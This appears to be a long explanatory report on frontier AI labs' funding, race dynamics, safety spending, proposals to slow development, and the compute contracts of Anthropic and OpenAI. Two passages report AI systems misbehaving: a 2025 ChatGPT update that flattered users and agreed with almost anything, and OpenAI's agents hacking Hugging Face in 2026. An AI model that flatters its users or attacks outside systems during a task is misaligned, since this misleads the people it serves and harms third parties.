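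The best point in the labs' favour is probably that even a small share of such a budget is a lot of money. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026, according to *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). Anthropic could match that with about 2% of one quarter's compute spending.

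Commercial success also pays for safety work outside the labs. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, described a "huge wave" of new safety funding from Anthropic's employees and from the foundation attached to OpenAI. Douglas worried that junior researchers might hesitate to criticise a company that could employ them or whose staff might fund them, and some people had told Douglas that they didn't want to antagonise Anthropic. The money can therefore increase safety research while making independent criticism of the labs rarer.

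### Influence over rivals and governments

The labs also argue that a successful company can improve its competitors' behaviour. The best example is their published safety policies. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order of publication doesn't prove that the later companies copied Anthropic, and similar wording doesn't show that the companies behave similarly.

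Labs have even more widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early version in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Capital helped the method spread only later, when OpenAI needed much larger models to show how well it worked in a chatbot.

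RLHF also made chatbots far more useful, which gave every competitor a commercial reason to copy it. Anthropic hoped that other developers would invest in safety research if it made models more valuable. That hope seems reasonable for methods that improve the product, but rivals have much less reason to copy a safeguard that only adds cost or delays a release. In notes on *Core views*, the technologist Andy Matuschak asked whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why they would. Matuschak also complained that Anthropic hadn't discussed the incentives of its own founders, funders and employees, all of whom stood to gain from moving faster.

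Influence over governments is harder to measure. Altman and Amodei both addressed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 about recent incidents involving AI agents. Bengio, who also spoke there, thought their speeches were very similar to his own. Running a frontier lab probably helped Altman and Amodei get invited, but Bengio does not run one, so a well-known scientist can reach the same audience.

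Some critics suspect that executives warn about AI to advertise their products or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the same people gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that many academics with no stake in the labs share their concern. Speaking up can also hurt a company. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, but not that governments have acted on them. Bengio did not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

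### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's other main argument is that releasing models gradually is safer than keeping them private until they are very powerful. It released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. In February 2023 Altman argued that people and institutions need time to adapt to AI, and that a lab learns things from real use that it can't predict. He also argued that gradual releases let everyone make mistakes while the consequences are still small.

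OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this. When it opened the model to customers, it worried most about political disinformation. In 2022 it reported that it had found many other kinds of abuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It hadn't expected some of these, or hadn't thought they would be so common. Internal testers would have struggled to think of everything that thousands of outside users tried.

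A failure in April 2025 fits the argument less well. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Public use did reveal the problem, though a more cautious company might have caught it by listening to its testers. OpenAI also thought that training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, a measure of customer satisfaction, had probably contributed to the problem.

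Learning from real use doesn't require the fastest or widest possible release. A few thousand approved users can uncover many problems, but a lab that needs revenue will want many millions of users. The argument also depends on early mistakes being small. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Benton (2026) recounted in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Developers may have learned a lot from the attack, but some of the harm fell on other people.

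### Whether a careful lab speeds up everyone else

The main objection to the labs' case is that a well-funded careful lab also speeds up AI progress. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it wrote that work meant to make AI safer could bring dangerous systems into use sooner, and that it had to prevent this. It called the choice a balancing act.

An example shows what the balance depends on. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once the industry has spent $200 billion in total making models more capable. Existing labs spend $40 billion a year on this and $1 billion on safety. A careful lab then joins them, spending $10 billion a year on capability and $1 billion on safety.

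| Case | Capability spending per year | Safety spending per year | Time until AI becomes dangerous | Safety spending by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing labs only | $40bn | $1bn | 5 years | $5bn |
| Careful lab joins | $50bn | $2bn | 4 years | $8bn |
| Careful lab joins and rivals spend $30bn more on capability | $80bn | $2bn | 2.5 years | $5bn |

If its rivals carry on as before, the careful lab brings the danger a year closer but raises the safety work done by then from $5 billion to $8 billion. Safety work increases because the lab spends ten cents on safety for every dollar on capability, while its rivals spend two and a half cents. If the rivals respond by spending much more on capability, the gain disappears and the world has half as long to prepare. New laws and international agreements take time however much the labs spend on research, so the lost years matter even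 when the safety budget grows.

The numbers are invented, and a dollar of safety research may achieve more with a better model to study. But the example shows that a careful lab can claim to help in this way only if it spends a larger share on safety than its rivals do, and outsiders can't compare the shares without the missing spending figures.

There is some evidence that rivals respond. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI said there was "vibrant competition", partly because of its own progress, and mentioned commercial products similar to ChatGPT. It offered this as a sign that its leadership could inspire others to advance its mission. A critic could take the same products as a sign that one successful release can lead more companies to compete. Anthropic held back the first Claude, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT in November 2022, so one lab's caution may do little to delay others.

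In his 2023 statement, Altman responded to the charge that labs were speeding up AI development. He argued that if labs develop powerful AI early, while chips are still fairly scarce, later progress may be more gradual because they won't have a huge stock of unused computing power for a sudden leap. This argument made more sense before the labs raised hundreds of billions of dollars to build more computing power.

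Anthropic's plan to use its models to build better ones has also made the concern more immediate, and faster progress is now a large part of what investors are paying for. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company amended its prospectus in November 2026 to add that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

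### Bengio's call for safety staff to leave

Several safety researchers at Anthropic had started to doubt this argument by autumn 2026. Joe Benton left its safety team in late August for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems, and wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

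On October 8 Bengio published an open letter asking researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He accepted that insiders had good reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. But he argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes clashed with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the idea that a careful lab must win. Each American company, he wrote, claims that it alone would deploy the technology morally. They can't all be right, and since every competitor can use this argument to justify going faster, it is a poor way to decide which of them should do so.

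Few people seem to have answered the letter directly, but the case for staying was already familiar. A lab whose safety researchers leave still has its chips and capital, and it can hire replacements who may be less careful. Some jobs also have no equivalent outside the labs, since nobody at a university can decide how Anthropic's Claude treats its users. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

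Bengio has argued that AI built to the design of his nonprofit, LawZero, need not cost more than existing models. But critics mentioned in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* worry that frontier models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that his design will come too late to matter. The labs originally made the same argument for raising capital.

The argument about replacements is strongest for one researcher leaving quietly. A group of senior people would be harder to replace, and a public departure can have other effects. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, and lab chiefs' calls for a slowdown in the same days added to it. Douglas suggested in November that the field needs both insiders and outside critics, but has put too much effort into working with the labs.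 That view seems more plausible than asking everyone to leave, though it gives an individual researcher little help in deciding what to do.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

People outside a lab can read its safety papers, test its released models and see which rivals copy its methods, but they know much less about the models it uses only internally. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written research with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

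Employees can make up for some of this if they feel free to talk. Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote their open letter after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

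## The case that competition and scarce computing power, not investors, set the pace

Some people accept that frontier AI labs move fast and need enormous sums, but doubt that investors set the pace. They think a lab would release models at about the same rate whoever funded it. Many customers can leave at short notice, so a lab funded by advertising would lose sales to a rival's better model just as one funded by shareholders would. Labs also can't get enough compute to meet demand, and in this view they raise capital because they need more chips to serve their customers.

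Anthropic in 2026 fits this description fairly well. It made an operating profit in the same quarter that it raised $65 billion. Mowshowitz thought its growth then slowed partly because rivals had stronger models, such as OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI fits less well. In March 2025 it agreed to a funding round of up to $40 billion. That was about three times its revenue for the whole year, so its investors were paying for demand they expected to come later.

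### Evidence that compute is scarce

Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that it bids against some of the world's richest technology companies. Its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported.

Anthropic's spending is better evidence of scarcity than a list of risks. It bought costly short-term compute even though this helped push it into an operating loss. Between May and October 2026 it also signed the series of deals to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips. Those deals could pay SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, more than it raised in its stock market listing. A lab with plenty of other suppliers would probably not finance a rival's owner on that scale. The shortage is uneven, though, since SpaceX evidently had chips it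 preferred to rent out.

Anthropic also spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. It has begun to arrange its own data centres through partners, under leases that will cost $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

But investors helped create this shortage. The labs bid for chips largely with money that investors gave them or that suppliers expect investors to provide. If OpenAI and Anthropic had raised half as much, they would have ordered fewer chips, and compute would probably be cheaper.

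A shortage of chips can also make a new release less profitable. Suppose a lab has enough chips to serve $5 billion of sales a month, but customers want $7 billion. If a better model raises demand to $9 billion, the lab earns nothing extra unless it raises prices or finds more chips. It may release the model anyway, because customers who leave for a rival may not come back. The shortage therefore explains the fundraising and the SpaceX deals better than it explains any hurry to release, which has more to do with rivals.

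### How a race lowers safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how rivalry can lead even teams that fear a disaster to take large risks. In their mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

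Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs know each other's capability, which is 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. It chooses to do so because it can expect only 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) if the leader wins.

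The leader can foresee this, so it reduces its own safety to 0.6. The follower would now have to go below 0.3 to win, for a payoff of slightly less than 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the follower exactly 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the follower gives up and the leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the follower has no reason to undercut once s − Δ = s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety and Δ is the gap in capability. The leader's safety is therefore

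s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. A closer race is more dangerous, and so is a race that the labs mind losing more. The more capable lab wins in every case, so it gives up safety only to stop its rival from overtaking it.

Knowing about rivals usually increases the risk. If each of the two labs knew only that its own capability and its rival's lay between 0 and 1, both would choose complete safety. Real labs, however, can test each other's products as soon as they go on sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also reported Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

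The percentages depend on invented inputs, and the model has a single race with one winner. Real labs release several AI models a year and can learn from small failures. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous.

### What cheaper capital does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out money, but capital buys chips and staff, so one can treat it as extra capability. The table shows how the two-lab example changes when cheaper capital adds 0.1 to a lab's capability.

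| Who gets the cheaper capital | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither lab | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both labs | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only the leader | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the follower | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% |

If both labs gain equally, the risk stays the same, although powerful AI presumably arrives sooner. This result supports the view that rivals matter more than investors. But capital affects safety when it helps a challenger catch up, and investors often fund challengers.

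Cheap capital can also bring in new competitors. If labs' capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and the enmity between labs, e, is still 0.5, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an average chance of disaster of 42% with two labs, 53% with three and 67% with five.

Large spending commitments may also make competition more dangerous, even if they don't cause it. A lab that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars could go bankrupt if a rival beats it, so it has more to lose from coming second. If such promises raise e from 0.5 to 0.75 in the original example, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%, the same as when only the follower gets cheaper capital.

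### When rivals can hold back together

If both labs in the example agreed on complete safety, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the follower could then do better still by breaking the agreement and winning with a safety level just under 0.7.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examined when companies can keep such agreements. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. On their account, being careful pays for a company if

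p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. The company receives a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is.

Suppose that, after allowing for the cost of accidents, a is $16 billion, b is zero, c is $20 billion and d is $6 billion. Rushing pays better whatever the rival does, so trust alone won't make a company careful. A $5 billion penalty for rushing reduces c to $15 billion and d to $1 billion. Being careful then pays better as long as the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too.

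Cooperation is easier when a company is more confident that others will cooperate, expects a better result from cooperating, or expects a worse result from not cooperating. Askell and colleagues thought that having several companies close to the front would make cooperation harder, because each would gain more by breaking an agreement. They also asked why drug companies, which race each other to market, don't abandon safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive.

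Industries can sometimes police themselves, but it seems to help if a regulator can punish offenders. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the nuclear regulator supports the inspection body.

They also doubted their own assumption that being first is worth a lot. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, labs have less reason to rush than they think.

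### Proposals to slow down together

If competition sets the pace, changing who funds one lab won't change it much, and any limit has to apply to all labs. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools that would make such a limit possible. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei.

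Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement saying that no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People who work at a lab may find it easier to blame competitors than their own employer's choices. But Google and Meta depend much less on outside investors than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so their employees' signatures are some evidence that the pressure doesn't come only from fundraising.

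The same Axios report shows that a lab can stop briefly on its own. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called for a slowdown. He thought limiting the speed of progress would require coordination across the industry, and that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies spend more time on safety without losing commercial advantage.

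*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and it would block training or release if safety had not kept up with capability. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. As Amodei described it, the wait would restrict only work on making future models more capable, so a lab could presumably still sell the new model and use it for safety research. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

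Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, interpreted the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors as well as from competition.

Competition explains the gap at least as well as investor pressure does. Amodei wants the longer wait if it applies to everyone, while investors who only wanted the next model sooner would dislike the wait whether or not it applied to everyone. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, so shareholders did not seem very upset, although share prices move for many reasons.

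Anthropic seemed unwilling to slow down alone in its October prospectus, but a month later it did so on a small scale, with a delay of six weeks. That delay is substantial if its American rivals are only a few months behind.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this was far too little. If AI escapes human control after six more model generations, a 14-day wait for each gains 84 days. By the same calculation, Amodei's proposed law would gain roughly 12 to 18 months. Häggström argued that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, a position Alexander had recently opposed.

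In the race model, a leading lab that gives up some of its capability narrows the gap and makes the race more dangerous, which is one reason to hesitate about stopping. But the model leaves out the possibility that a lab that stopped would persuade governments or rivals to act, which is much of what supporters of stopping hope for.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to protect a company from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small developers can't. A $100 million compliance bill, for example, would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate, but 100% of annual sales for a start-up that sells $100 million a year.

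According to Parekh, Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most small developers. A start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the cost, which could reduce competition. In the race model, fewer competitors generally means less risk, so the rules could make AI safer while also protecting Anthropic's profits.

Other critics wanted regulation but didn't trust the labs to design it. In September, Noah (2026) warned in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

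Leaders of several other labs seem to want common limits. On the day Amodei published his outline, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact. But VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws, only a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Investors who back several labs

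Critics of the labs' funding can reply that investors pay for the competition. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes AI companies as racing to win market share and to "attract investor cash". Without outside capital, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have stayed at the frontier. Google and Meta would have carried on with advertising money, but with fewer close rivals. Investors therefore affect how many labs compete and how closely matched they are, even if they never ask anyone to release a model early.

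Some investors also back rival labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google runs its own lab and owns part of Anthropic. In principle, shared ownership could make the race safer. An investor with 5% of each of two labs loses nothing overall if $100 billion of value moves from one to the other. If such investors ran both labs, e would be close to zero and neither lab would have much reason to cut safety to win.

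But these investors also sell compute. Suppose a chipmaker owns 5% of both labs, and they agree to slow down and buy $40 billion less of its hardware. If the saving makes the labs worth $40 billion more in total, the chipmaker's shares gain $2 billion. But if it makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it loses $20 billion in profit, so it would want both labs to keep buying, whichever was ahead.

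An investor with stakes in several labs might struggle to slow them down even if it wanted to. Microsoft and Nvidia, for instance, bought non-voting shares in Anthropic's November sale. Suppliers may have more effect through what they learn about a lab. Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, and use this to compete with it.

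## How binding the computing contracts are, and what a delay would cost

A lab's computing bills put more pressure on it if it can't avoid paying them. The published totals include both contracts that nobody can cancel and projects that may never start, and about half of Anthropic's total is due after 2030.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

In its amended prospectus of November 10, 2026, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for compute. About $70.7 billion, or 8% of the total, falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

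In the November 2 version, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion, or 24%, was conditional or could be ended early. It left out another $150 billion to $175 billion because those contracts had no fixed dollar amount, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains. Most of this seems to be for extra Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) put at $125 billion to $150 billion.

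Some of the conditions are quite loose. Nscale, a data centre company, only has to make its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a similar company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Anthropic may therefore end up paying less than the total, but nearly all of the next year's bill is firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion with such conditions or exits falls due by September 2027. Of the $69.8 billion Anthropic then expected to pay over the year, $65.5 billion, or 94%, had neither.

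### Why the October totals were lower

Before November, press totals for Anthropic's computing contracts ranged from $518 billion to $750 billion. Anthropic had left the overall figure blank in its first public prospectus, as Rijo pointed out, so reporters added up individual contracts and differed on which to include.

The lowest total came from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters story, lists $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, $161.2 billion of leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion with Musk's xAI and just over $20 billion with AMD. These six add up to $518 billion but leave out Nscale, Lambda and others. The first four make up 80% of the sum, which matches the approximate share that Anthropic said it either could not cancel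 or would have to pay regardless of use.

Forlini's October total of $542 billion to $567 billion included $417 billion of contracts and $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity. The November total excludes that later capacity, so the comparable October figure is $417 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Parekh, citing the draft, also reported $750 billion, but up to $150 billion of that was still under negotiation.

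Anthropic's commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, rose by about $60 billion between the draft and the November 2 amendment. The November total covers contracts Anthropic signed after September 30 and leases that had not yet begun.

### Four ways to buy compute

In a cloud purchase, the supplier owns the data centre and the lab pays to use it. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic had used only $90 billion of Amazon's capacity by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion. Sean calculates that the three minimums, spread evenly over the contracts, come to about $34 billion a year. The suppliers must deliver the capacity before they can collect the money.

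In a chip lease, the lab rents the machines themselves for several years, and lenders often pay for them upfront. Augment described one planned deal in which a company set up for the purpose would borrow roughly $36 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent would repay the lenders. Broadcom would give the better-protected lenders some cover if the chips lost more value than expected.

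Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's name for the data centres that its partners build and run for it. The partners find the land and power, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. It reserves the space early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". If demand is lower than expected, it may still owe rent on the buildings but can avoid some spending on chips. Anthropic Direct includes leased chips, so adding its $125.2 billion of rent to the Broadcom leases would probably count some money twice.

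Short-term rental covers demand that the long contracts can't meet. It cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending. Total compute spending was 58 cents for every dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

That expense is partly a result of cautious planning. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic based its commitments on a weak growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten. It was therefore likely to run short of chips and have to rent more at a high price.

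The table shows the largest contracts with a named supplier.

| Supplier | Kind of contract | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Cloud purchase | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | Cloud purchase | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Must pay any shortfall; can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
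| Microsoft | Cloud purchase | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Can cancel if Microsoft breaks the contract, or cancel the part Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom | Chip leases | About $161.2bn in the September draft | Several years | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Short-term rental | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |

### The SpaceX agreements

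The gap between a contract's announced value and what the buyer is bound to pay is widest in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion, with monthly payments of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

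Anthropic can't cancel one of the two agreements before January 2027, or the other before March 2027. After those dates, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027. Eight months at the full rate, from October to May, would cost about $25 billion, so from October on Anthropic is firmly committed to no more than about a fifth of the headline figure.

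SpaceX, a direct competitor of Anthropic, can take away a large part of Anthropic's compute with three months' notice. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US market regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

Anthropic's bill for the next 12 months seems to include SpaceX payments only until the earliest date Anthropic can leave. Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of the $69.8 billion to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining roughly $20 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice at the first opportunity. A full year at $3.1 billion a month would cost $37 billion, so Anthropic could spend well over $70.7 billion if it keeps the chips.

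### OpenAI's deals of 2025

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know its obligations mainly from announcements and leaks. It announced most of its largest deals in 2025, and their terms are listed below. Several of these deals specify electric power in gigawatts instead of a price. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Month in 2025 | Partner | What the companies announced | How firm it was |
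| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Stargate, with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX | $500bn of data centres over four years | An intention, with the cost shared |
| July | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, later valued at over $300bn across five years | A contract, forming part of Stargate |
| September | Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and up to $100bn of investment by Nvidia | A letter of intent |
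| October | AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | A contract, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| October | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029 | A term sheet, which comes before a full contract |
| October | Microsoft | A further $250bn of cloud services | A contract |
| November | Amazon | $38bn of cloud services over seven years | A contract |

Adding up OpenAI's computing deals would count some capacity twice. The Oracle contract is part of Stargate, for example, and a data centre that Oracle builds may hold Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but much of that was not yet under firm contract.

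The Nvidia deal changed most. Instead of making the $100 billion investment described in its letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia put $30 billion into the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon expanded their deal by $100 billion over eight years.

OpenAI also told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. That looked like a cut from $1.4 trillion, though it covered a shorter period. By July, OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautioned that the July figure may include more kinds of spending than the February one.

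These are spending plans, which OpenAI can change more easily than its contracts. The best figure for the contracts is the roughly $665 billion of purchase commitments that The Information found in OpenAI's financial statements and reported no later than June 22. OpenAI's own capital spending was only $46 million in the first quarter of 2026, because other companies build and own most of the data centres it uses.

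The Oracle, Microsoft and enlarged Amazon contracts add up to $688 billion, slightly more than the reported total of $665 billion, so that total can't include all three in full. It probably consists mostly of cloud contracts like these, and the gigawatts of capacity announced with Nvidia and Broadcom probably add little to it.

OpenAI's partners are also taking on more of the financial risk. Between May and July, OpenAI cut its forecast of the cash it would use up by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its spending plans were larger than in February. Stan attributes the cut to partners financing much of the building. In July, Nvidia discussed guaranteeing $250 billion (S$322 billion) for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio that would cost more than $500 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026).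 Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI couldn't.

The deal they reached in August was smaller. Nvidia agreed to back the first phase with up to $105 billion, and OpenAI secured up to about 8 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028.

### Following Amazon's money to Anthropic and back

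Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported that critics call the Ohio plan circular because Nvidia would be supporting a customer that buys Nvidia's chips.

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes. In April 2026, Anthropic signed a contract to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. According to capefearadvisors, citing Amazon's accounts, Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing. The credit gives Anthropic some reason to accept new capacity on schedule.

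Suppose Amazon invests $100 in Anthropic, Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, and the service costs Amazon $60 to provide. Amazon reports $100 of sales and $40 of profit, but no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, Amazon has spent $60 on providing computing and received $100 of Anthropic's shares in return.

The $100 of sales is circular and isn't evidence that anyone else wants AI. If Anthropic then failed, Amazon would lose both its investment and a large customer. But Amazon does provide real computing, and Anthropic uses much of it to serve its own paying customers. Whether the arrangement makes sense in the long run depends on those customers.

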